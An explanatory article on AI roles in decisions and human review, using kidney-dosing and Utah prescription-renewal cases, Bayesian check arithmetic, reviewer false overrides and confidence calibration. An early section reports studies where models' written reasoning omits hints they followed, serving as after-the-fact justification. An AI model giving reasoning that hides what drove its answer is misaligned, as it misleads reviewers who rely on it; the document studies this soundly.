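# When AI Should Check and When It Should Decide: Uncertain Reasoning and Human Review

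## What does it mean for an AI system to check, advise or decide?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now suggest diagnoses, draft legal documents, write software and prove theorems. Much of their output is right, but some is wrong in ways that a reader cannot easily see, because the reasoning behind it is long, specialised or hidden. Anyone who deploys such a system therefore has to settle what part it plays in a decision, and who or what checks its output before people rely on it.

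### How a language model reaches an answer

Most such systems are built around a large language model, a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to estimate how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after any passage. To answer a question, the model picks a token according to those likelihoods, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. Developers also train the model further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic test.

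Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can help the model reach its answer because it computes each new step from the text so far, much as a person doing long multiplication can use a digit they wrote down earlier. But the model produces the steps the way it produces all its text, one likely token after another. This process doesn't guarantee that the steps are correct, or that they led to the answer.

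Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer by planting a hint in the question. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently follow the hint but never mention it in their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that models specially trained in reasoning acknowledge the hint less than 20% of the time. Another test compares the answer a model gives straight away with the one it gives after a chain of thought. If the two match, the reasoning may have been unnecessary, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes some of it as justification after the fact. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also notes that the written steps are more trustworthy on problems the model cannot solve without them.

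A wrong answer can also follow from steps that are mostly right. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free AI assistants for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. One patient was a two-year-old girl who weighed 10 kg and was on dialysis at a very high flow. Claude, Anthropic's model, correctly converted the machine's flow to about 1,390 mL an hour and applied standard equations for how fast the drug leaves the body. It then recommended 320–400 mg a day. Based on their reading of the literature, the investigators recommended 80–120 mg per kilogram, or 800–1,200 mg for this child. Claude also overstated its own dose tenfold, giving it as 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour instead of 1.3–1.7. A hurried reader would have seen a page of plausible equations and then a dose that was at most half the recommended minimum.

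Hambrick and colleagues blame token prediction, arguing that models match patterns in text rather than calculate. That seems too sweeping, because the model got the flow conversion right. Even so, correct equations on the page are weak evidence that the model used them to get its final number.

### Four roles, one prescription

A patient with diabetes and chronic kidney disease might take metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar. The kidneys clear metformin from the body. As they fail, the drug builds up, and a physician has to lower the dose or stop the drug. An AI system can take part in this decision in four ways, which differ in who acts first and who makes the final decision.

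| Role | Who acts first | Who has the last word | What an AI error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | The physician writes the prescription; the AI looks for mistakes | The physician | A false alarm wastes a second look; a missed mistake stays in place |
| Second opinion | The physician works out a dose and asks the AI the same question | The physician | A misleading suggestion may displace a correct dose |
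| Drafter | The AI prepares the prescription | The physician, who approves or rejects it | A bad draft wastes time, or reaches the patient if the physician misses the error |
| Decider | The AI issues the prescription | The AI | The patient takes a wrong dose |

Hospitals and pharmacies already use software as a checker, and much of it runs on fixed rules without a language model. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* summarises studies of such systems. One system warned pharmacists when a dose exceeded the limit for the patient's kidney function, and the dosing error rate was 33% with the warnings and 49% without them. Another picked out metformin prescriptions for patients with reduced kidney function. Pharmacists and clinical pharmacologists reviewed the alerts and asked prescribers to reduce or stop the drug in 240 patients, and the prescribers agreed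 in 191 cases. A false alarm in this process takes up staff time, but both the reviewer and the prescriber would have to accept it before the patient's treatment changed.

The benefit of decision support varies a good deal from place to place. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* pools four trials in which decision support made appropriate kidney dosing 1.76 times as likely on average. In a new setting, that ratio would probably fall between 0.75 and 4.14, and a ratio below 1 would mean that appropriate dosing had become less likely.

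A second opinion influences a physician more than a warning does, because it gives a complete answer. In the antibiotic study, the assistants' doses agreed with the investigators' consensus 63% of the time on average, from 28% for Google's Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a medical assistant. When one investigator asked the same assistant the same question three times, the daily doses sometimes differed by as much as 1,000%. The study tested free versions from mid-2025 on only three cases, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The results still show that a physician who asks once and treats the reply as a colleague's considered view may get a dose that experts would disagree with or that the assistant would change if asked again.

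The state of Utah has a contract that provides for an AI system to move from drafting to deciding. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs the system, which renews existing prescriptions for metformin and other drugs. The software verifies the prescription, asks about side effects, other drugs, recent illness and laboratory tests, and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. It is not allowed to change a dose. If the metformin patient's kidneys have worsened since the last prescription, the system should refer the case, because a routine renewal would be dangerous.

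Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a physician reviews every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews each renewal after it goes out. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase by requiring each group of medications to reach 250 prescriptions separately. The software does the same task throughout and its code doesn't have to change, but after the first phase it decides on renewals instead of drafting them for a physician.

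Results from the first five months suggest how much that step matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, but they still disagreed with roughly one recommended renewal in eleven. Each disagreement took a physician some time, but if the AI had been deciding rather than drafting, those prescriptions would have gone to the pharmacy. This would not necessarily have caused serious harm. An early status note, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rated the disagreements reported by then between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

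A reviewer makes the final decision only if it can stop the action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, where the action can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what happens next. For example, a physician who can object to a prescription but cannot block it is only advising, regardless of job title.

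Other classifications sort systems by how much of the work the machine does. *Who Determines What Is Relevant?*, a Communications of the ACM paper on rating search results, uses a scale that runs from human judgment through "model in the loop" and "human in the loop" to full automation. The scale omits machines that review a person's finished work. Only in that role does the person commit to an answer before seeing the machine's.

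### Kinds of check, and when they happen

An output is consequential if an error in it can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, money or rights, or if nobody can easily undo it. For example, a metformin dose is consequential, unlike the wording of the reminder to collect the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy applies much the same criteria. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm gets larger and harder to reverse. The office's prescribing pilots have so far excluded controlled substances, emergency care and unstable patients.

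A hard check gives a mechanical result that anyone can reproduce. A program that recalculates units is a hard check, and it would have caught the tenfold slip in the toddler's dose. It would have passed the dose itself, unless someone had also given it the range of 80–120 mg per kilogram. A hard check tests only what is in its specification, the exact statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. In a soft check, someone reads the case and judges whether the reasoning is sound. Machines can do soft checks too. For example, Doctronic's safety plan includes a language model that reviews every patient interaction.

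When people do the checking, they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it or to overlook what the system did not flag. A physician may approve the metformin patient's renewal despite a poor kidney result on the same screen, or may never look for one because the checking software raised no alarm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that the risk is greater when time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. How often reviewers miss such errors varies by task.

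Timing matters as much as the kind of check. Prior review examines each output before it takes effect, so it can prevent harm, but a person must review every case. An audit examines a sample afterwards. It can estimate the error rate and reveal patterns in the errors, but it protects few of the patients whose prescriptions have already gone out. Suppose ten wrong prescription renewals go out in a month and physicians audit a random 5% of that month's output. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%; with a 10% sample it is about 65%. To catch the error, the physician auditing that renewal must also recognise it as wrong.

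A monthly audit of 30-day renewals may also come too late, reaching a patient's file after the patient has finished the tablets. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes another Utah pilot with faster review, in which Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams. Physicians approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily after issue, and then check a sample every week.

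An appeal begins when someone objects. Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician at any point in the renewal process, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it back to a physician. Appeals take little time overall because nobody reviews unchallenged cases. But a patient whose kidney function has declined without symptoms has no reason to complain, so a right of appeal does little against errors that the affected person cannot see.

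### New problems and new structures

No two patients are identical, so nearly every prescription is in some sense a new problem. Suppose the metformin patient is 71, has moderately reduced kidney function and has just started a diuretic. There may be no record of that exact combination, but it is a new problem in a familiar field, because the rules that govern it are standard and a model with good medical training has encountered them many times.

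For the toddler on dialysis, following the familiar rule that failing kidneys call for a lower dose could have left an infection untreated. Her machine was running at four times the flow in the study's other dialysis case, and her own kidneys were still producing urine, so the drug was leaving her body by two routes. A problem is structurally new to a model when its rules, its causes and effects, or the method it requires differ from what the model was trained on, even if it looks familiar. This case could be structurally new to one model but not to another that had enough training on dialysis dosing. Terms like "kidney failure" and "antibiotics" don't indicate whether it is new to a given model.

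Other cases are hard because experts have no settled answer. Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, gave four models 100 invented kidney patients and asked which protective drugs were missing. The instructions spelled out the thresholds for two drug classes, and the models found 97–100% of those omissions. For patients with almost no kidney function, the main guideline makes no recommendation about starting a third class. The models followed the investigators' own rule in 10% to 85% of these cases, and gave an explicit reason each time they did not. Yeh and colleagues caution against reading the low figures as clinical error. A check can show what policy a model follows in such a case, but there is no agreed answer to mark it against.

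### The policy under examination

One common-sense policy for all these situations is to treat AI output as strong but provisional evidence, and to have a person evaluate it when the consequences are serious. The evidence is strong to the extent that the system has done well on similar tasks, and provisional until someone or something has checked the answer at hand. US law has a similar policy for software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that such software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device only if, among other conditions, health professionals can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

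In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, worried that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) defended the decision on the basis that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That defence depends on how well the physicians catch wrong renewals, and it will no longer apply once the pilot enters its second phase.

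## How much should an unchecked AI answer count?

A reader who treats an AI answer as strong but provisional evidence needs to know roughly how likely it is to be right before anyone has checked it. Statisticians call this probability a prior, and it can be estimated from the system's record on similar tasks. If the system has been right on 96% of them, the prior for its next answer is 96%. It would then take quite good contrary evidence to make the answer more likely wrong than right. But a hospital that acted on 1,000 such answers would still act on about 40 wrong ones.

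### Updating on a check

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising a prior when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong. A 96% chance is 96 to 4, or 24 to 1. After a check:

new odds = old odds × (share of right answers that get this result ÷ share of wrong answers that get it)

Aksu (2026) derives this in *Odds Law* for any check that accepts or rejects an answer. If a check passes right and wrong answers equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change.

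Suppose the odds that an answer is right are 24 to 1, and a check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, raising them to 114 to 1, a 99.1% chance of being right. A fail multiplies them by 0.05/0.80, or one sixteenth, lowering them to 1.5 to 1, so an answer that fails this fairly good check is still 60% likely to be right.

Of 1,000 answers, 960 are right and 40 are wrong. The check fails 48 of the right ones and 32 of the wrong ones, so 48 of the 80 failures, or 60%, are false alarms. A failed check is therefore a good reason to look more closely at an answer, but not to reverse it automatically.

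If a system is right only half the time, the odds that an answer is correct start at 1 to 1. Passing a check raises them to 4.75 to 1, or about 83%, so roughly one in six passed answers is wrong. Failing the check lowers the chance to about 6%, which makes it reasonable to throw the answer out. A second, fully independent pass would raise the chance to about 96%, about the same as for an unchecked answer from the better system.

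### Choosing the record

The prior depends on which past tasks count as similar, a set statisticians call the reference class. Choosing a different set can change the prior a great deal, even for one company's systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that carry out software tasks over many steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August 1 to October 18 agents succeeded without human intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

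The table applies the same hypothetical check to these figures and to OpenAI's October estimate for all tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

| Reference class | Before the check | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | 61% | 2% |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 80% | 5% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 95% | 19% |

An engineer who used the general figure for a piece of serving code would estimate 80% after a pass, but the better estimate is 61%.

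These figures are rough priors. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI said that an AI classifier had judged whether tasks succeeded and that the results excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The November report used an updated method. The figures also count finished tasks, and an agent that visibly gets stuck has failed without misleading anyone, so they don't show how often delivered code was silently wrong. They also go out of date. The two-to-four-hour figure was 23% in March, though EconoTimes notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

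Averages over a mixed set of tasks predict accuracy reasonably well until the mix changes. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) tested this on arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, predicting how accurate a small model would be after it had read another model's worked solution. Predictions from rates pooled over all five levels were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points when the mix stayed the same. When all the problems came from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 for rates estimated separately at each level.

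The same thing could happen with Utah's prescription renewals. Physicians agreed with the Doctronic system 91% of the time on average, but that figure may not hold for smaller, riskier groups, such as metformin patients with worsening kidneys. Utah later decided to count each group of medications separately, which at least gives each group its own record.

Narrower classes contain fewer past cases, so their error rates are less certain. A system with two errors in 50 tasks has a 96% record, but the standard 95% confidence interval for its true error rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. If the true rate is 14%, an answer that passes the example check is 97% likely to be right instead of 99%. Even an error-free record leaves some uncertainty, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) points out. A system that makes no errors in 100 independent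 tasks could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3%.

It may also be hard to tell which class a problem belongs to. Reitich tested six visible features of school mathematics problems, including length and how many numbers they contained, and found they explained little of the variation in how a second model's review affected accuracy. A model's stated confidence might sort answers more finely, but only if it tracks the model's accuracy.

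### Counting the same evidence twice

A convincing explanation should usually add little to a reader's confidence in an AI answer. The same model produced both, and the answers behind the 96% record probably came with explanations too, so the prior already includes the value of a typical explanation.

A convincing explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers come with one more often than wrong answers do. Suppose 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones come with an explanation that a busy reader would accept. The explanation then raises the odds that the answer is right from 24 to 1 to 27 to 1, or from 96% to 96.4%. A reader who gave it as much weight as the check above would put the odds at 114 to 1. The toddler's antibiotic dose, which was far too low, came with an explanation of this kind.

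Aksu's formula addresses this case by requiring the checker's errors to be independent of the system's, given whether the answer is right or wrong. Roughly, the checker must be no more likely to miss a mistake the system made than any other mistake. In the example of 1,000 answers, eight wrong ones pass the check. A second check with independent errors would let through one or two of those eight, but one with exactly the same blind spots as the first would let through all eight, so its approval would add no evidence that an answer is right.

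The explanation is still useful because people can check it. A pharmacist who recalculates the dose from its equations, or looks up the recommended range, has new evidence because the result no longer depends on the model.

### When review reduces errors

So far the check has only changed how much to believe an answer. Reviewers also change answers, and some of their changes turn right answers into wrong ones, which are false overrides. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong before review, *d* the share of wrong outputs that review corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that review spoils. Review then removes *e* × *d* of the errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*, so it reduces errors if

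*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Reitich derives the same condition in different letters. It is pure bookkeeping and holds for any reviewer, human or machine.

With *e* = 4%, *d* = 60% and *f* = 2%, reviewing 1,000 outputs corrects 24 of the 40 wrong ones and leaves 16. It also spoils about 19 of the 960 right ones, so the total falls from 40 errors to about 35, a small reduction for reading 1,000 outputs. Review breaks even at a false override rate of 0.04 × 0.60/0.96, or 2.5%. At 3%, it would leave about 45 errors, more than the original 40.

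Dividing both sides by *e* × *f* shows that *d*/*f* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*, the prior odds that an unreviewed output is right. If those odds are 24 to 1, a reviewer has to be more than 24 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. The reviewer in the example is 30 times as likely. If the system is right half the time, any ratio above 1 is enough. So as AI systems improve, a reviewer whose own habits stay the same can go from helpful to harmful. Reitich calculates that once a system is 95% accurate, even a reviewer who corrects every error does net harm if the false override rate is above 1 in 19.

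The catch rate *d* has to count errors that review fixes, not just those it flags. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits it into the chance of flagging a wrong claim and the chance of then repairing it, and splits *f* the same way. The check from earlier flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If each answer is a yes or no and someone reverses every flagged one, *d* is 80% and *f* is 5%. Errors then rise from 40 to 56, even though the check is fairly good. If instead a person reviews the 80 flagged answers, repairs three quarters of the wrong ones and spoils 40% of the right ones, *d* is 60% and *f* is 2%, as in the example. Spoiling 40% of the flagged right answers is poor work, and halving that rate would bring the total down to about 26 errors.

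The second term matters a lot when language models revise their answers. Reitich discusses a 2024 result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4, now an old model, reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems. The number right fell from 191 to 183, so the model spoiled at least eight right answers. It could have spoiled as many as 17 if it also corrected all nine wrong ones. *SIRIS* (2026) had newer models review their own decisions to keep or drop recommendations from a flawed simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and spoiled 10, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and spoiled 15, a net gain of only two.

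A reviewer can detect many errors without being useful. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model that reviewed its own work detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors and produced the only significant gain. The self-reviewing model did little damage mainly because its objections had little effect. Of the 18 correct answers it rejected, 15 stayed the same after revision and three became wrong.

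The 60% catch rate in the example is an assumption, but a reasonable one. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker detected 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers planted in scientific papers. Catch rates for people who review AI output vary widely with the task.

### Cost and harm

Fewer errors may still not be worth the price. Lonkar compares the two options for a single output. Accepting it unreviewed costs, on average, the chance that it is wrong times the loss from an error. Review costs the reviewer's time plus the same loss times whatever chance of error remains afterwards. Review is worthwhile when

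*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

where *q* is the chance that the output is right, *r* the chance of error after review, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error.

In the worked example, review lowers the chance of error from 4% to 3.52%. At $5 each, reviewing all 1,000 answers costs $5,000 and prevents 4.8 errors, so it pays only when an error costs more than about $1,040. If a person reviews only the 80 answers that fail an automatic check, review prevents the same 4.8 errors for $400. It then pays when an error costs more than about $83, ignoring the cost of running the check.

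The loss *L* depends on how bad the error is and how easily someone can undo it. A second message can correct a wrongly worded reminder. For a wrong prescription, *L* depends partly on whether a pharmacist notices before the patient takes the tablets. When nobody can reverse the harm, *L* equals the full harm, and even a small drop in the error rate can justify a lot of review.

Reviewers also have limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that the number of outputs multiplied by the time a proper review takes cannot exceed the hours reviewers have. When there are too many outputs, reviewers skip some or hurry all of them, and the catch rate falls. The paper cites evidence that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents when promotions left them less time per application, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. In the worked example, with *f* still at 2%, review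 stops helping once the catch rate drops below 48%. An office that doubles its AI output without adding reviewers could easily reach that point.

### Unequal harms and unknown rates

The inequality gives every error the same weight. Lonkar objects to this kind of scoring in finance, where a misread letter in a paragraph and a dropped minus sign can count the same. With prescriptions, wrongly blocking a safe metformin renewal may delay a patient's tablets by a few days, while wrongly approving an unsafe one may be dangerous. Suppose the false override rate were 5%, so that review corrected 24 errors and introduced 48. Review would still reduce total harm if the corrected errors were, on average, more than twice as harmful as the new ones. Weighting errors by harm can also lower the estimated benefit of review, if reviewers fix misspelled drug names but miss tenfold doses.

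The formulas also need rates that people rarely know. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to AI reports by assuming that the AI's error rates are known, an assumption it calls a useful benchmark. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows what a reviewer might do with known rates. In its experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 received drafts based on company financial statements, along with the true error rate and the costs of checking. The model nearly always checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the point where checking became worthwhile. A physician who reviews renewals usually doesn't know the error rate in advance.

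The rates also depend on what the reviewer sees. Reitich had a small model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its own program, and 100 when it also saw another model's attempt.

An organisation's own log of changes can mislead it about how often the AI is wrong and how well reviewers catch its errors. In the worked example, the log would show about 43 changed outputs. A manager might conclude that the AI was wrong 4.3% of the time and that the reviewers caught everything, when 19 of those changes introduced new errors and the reviewers missed 16 of the AI's errors. Lonkar recommends recording four outcomes separately: errors that the reviewer corrected, errors that the reviewer accepted, correct outputs that the reviewer changed, and unclear cases that went to someone else. This requires another judge to examine a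 sample of outputs, including ones the reviewer left unchanged. The sample also has to be large, because distinguishing a false override rate of 2% from the break-even rate of 2.5% takes roughly 3,000 correct outputs that a reviewer has already checked.

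## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A system's record on similar tasks doesn't show which of its new answers are wrong. A confidence score for each answer could help, if wrong answers usually got lower scores than right ones. Grouping the system's past answers by score would create narrower reference classes, each with its own prior probability of error.

### Where confidence scores come from

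The simplest method is to have the model answer a question and then state the probability that its answer is right. It generates that number the same way it generates any other text, so the answers it rates at 90% may not be right nine times in ten. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tried ten ways of asking and kept the best. Even then, stated confidence was only loosely related to accuracy in the nine open models they tested.

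A program can also read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it chose. Developers usually take their geometric mean, so that an answer doesn't score low just because it is long. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, that is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. But token probabilities depend on wording as well as substance. A model may split its probability between "500 mg" and "half a gram", which lowers the score even though both are the same dose. If its reasoning has already produced a wrong dose, it may give a probability near 1 to the tokens that repeat it. A variant of this method shows the model a proposed answer and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token.

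Agreement among repeated samples avoids some of these problems. If a user asks the same question 20 times and 14 replies recommend 500 mg, that answer scores 70%. For free text, a program first has to group replies that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, a measure from Farquhar and colleagues, describes how widely the replies spread over the groups. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the groups, where *p* is each group's share of the replies. It is 0 when all the replies agree, 0.88 for a split of 14 to 6, and 1 for an even split between two answers.

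Repeating the question exposed some of the unstable doses in the antibiotic study. But Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that agreement between answers can miss systematic errors. For example, an assistant that always cut the dose because the kidneys were failing would give consistent answers even when the cut was a mistake.

Developers can also train an estimator to predict whether an answer is right. Terven and colleagues trained one on 8,000 answers that a program had marked right or wrong. Zollo and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a second reply to the same question would match the first, which requires no marked answers. Once trained, their estimator needs only one reply. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained the answering model itself to state how likely it was to be right, once before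 reasoning and again after answering, and rewarded it when those probabilities were close to its actual results.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if, of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% are right. Researchers use three measures to judge scores:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. Zero is perfect.
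- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

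Suppose three systems each give the same 960 right answers and 40 wrong ones, but report different confidence.

| System | Confidence reported | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Errors among the 100 least confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% for every answer | 0 | 0.038 | 0.50 | About 4, picked at random |
| B | 99% for 900 answers, 69% for 100 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.85 | 31 |
| C | 100% for the same 900, 90% for the same 100 | 0.03 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 31 |

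System A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives right and wrong answers the same score, so a reviewer using its scores to find errors would do no better than picking answers at random. System C is overconfident, but its scores separate right answers from wrong ones as well as B's do. Its developer could correct the overconfidence by replacing each score with the recorded accuracy of answers given that score. This wouldn't help system A, because its right and wrong answers would still share the same score.

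Real systems can behave like A. Finlay and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model by several methods, and one method produced an ECE of 0.023, close to the best, but an AUROC of 0.508. That model was right on about 83% of the problems, but its confidence gave almost no indication of which ones.

Zollo and colleagues compared the main signals on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, averaging over 36 combinations of model and task.

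| Signal | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities, whole reply | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.297 | 0.622 |
| Estimator trained on agreement between replies | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Estimator trained on marked answers | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

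Agreement among 100 samples was the best way to rank answers by how likely they were to be right, but it requires 100 extra replies to every question. Even then, a wrong answer would rank above a right one about one time in six. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to the strongest current systems.

### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and sends the rest elsewhere. The share of questions it answers is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its selective risk. If system B answers everything, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 4%. With a threshold of 95%, it answers 900 of the 1,000 questions and gets nine wrong, so coverage falls to 90% and risk to 1%. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. System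 A's curve is flat, because dropping answers at random leaves the error rate at 4%.

Where to put the threshold depends on costs. If doubtful questions go to someone who never errs, Lonkar's condition for skipping review means that the system should answer only when its chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

where *c* is the cost of a referral and *L* the loss from an error. This is a simple form of Chow's reject option. If a referral costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 95%. The rule needs *p* to be a real probability, so good ranking isn't enough here. System C would answer all 1,000 questions at any threshold below 90%, although a fifth of its caution is missing where it matters: the answers it rates at 90% are right only 69% of the time.

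Terven and colleagues tested confidence thresholds of 65% and 85% on Qwen3-14B, an open model. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the system with their trained estimator answered 30.9% of the questions on average and got 14.5% of those wrong. Using the model's own recalibrated score instead, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. They then applied the estimator unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, where the system answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. At the 85% threshold, where a calibrated system should be wrong less than 15% of the time, the error rate was 11.3% on TriviaQA and 33.8% on NQ-Open. The automatic marking caused some of those errors by rejecting right answers in an unexpected form. After a partial human review of the marking, the estimator still showed no clear advantage on NQ-Open over a system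 that never answers.

### Guarantees and the assumption behind them

Conformal prediction sets its threshold with a mathematical guarantee. For example, a developer takes 99 past questions with known answers and scores how badly each right answer fits the model's output. The score could be one minus the probability the model gave that answer. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer that fits at least as well as the 90th best of those 99. If the new question is of the same kind as the old ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the answers returned. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor one will return long lists.

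The assumption that new cases are "of the same kind" as the old ones is called exchangeability. It means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled them together.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average case, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it may not hold for each subgroup. A 90% guarantee could hold across all prescription renewals while results were much worse for patients whose kidneys are failing. The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among the questions a system answers instead of abstaining, a distinction made in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026). Suppose a system answers only when its list has a single entry, which happens for 500 of 1,000 questions. A 90% guarantee allows 100 misses across all 1,000.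 If all of them fell among those 500, a fifth of the system's answers would be wrong.

Other methods do certify that error rate. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn-then-Test, a method that starts with a strict threshold and loosens it step by step on marked examples, stopping when the error rate could plausibly exceed the target. This guarantee also assumes exchangeability.

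The guarantee no longer holds when the tasks change, as Siahkali, Verma and Gupta explain in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026). If the new questions are harder, their right answers tend to fit the model's output less well, and more than 10% fall outside the list. The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), lists that were guaranteed to include the right answer 90% of the time did so only 74% of the time when the model saw other models unanimously give a wrong answer.

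### Calibration on unfamiliar tasks

Three 2026 papers measured what happens to calibration when a system moves to tasks unlike those used to tune it.

| Test | ECE on familiar tasks | ECE after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Zollo and colleagues: from one mathematics set to another | 0.046 | 0.095 |
| Zollo and colleagues: from one question-answering set to another | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Finlay and colleagues: from mathematics to general knowledge | 0.028 | 0.082 |
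| Finlay and colleagues: from mathematics to graduate-level science | 0.028 | 0.093 |
| Finlay and colleagues: from mathematics to obscure facts | 0.028 | 0.296 |
| Saeed and colleagues: average of nine altered settings | 0.018 | 0.087 |

The training still helped. On the obscure facts, which the 7-billion-parameter model got right only 5% of the time, a version rewarded only for correct answers had an ECE of 0.789. Fine-tuning and rescaling also lowered the ECE of the smaller of Saeed and colleagues' two main models from 0.289 to 0.087. But recalibration can also make calibration worse. When Zollo and colleagues recalibrated token probabilities on one mathematics set and applied the recalibration to the other, the ECE was 0.140, compared with 0.101 for the raw probabilities.

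A model can separately fail to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong. The AUROC of Finlay and colleagues' model was about 0.81 on both mathematics and general knowledge, but only 0.585 on the science questions. A reviewer who used its ranking to choose which science answers to check would do little better than picking at random.

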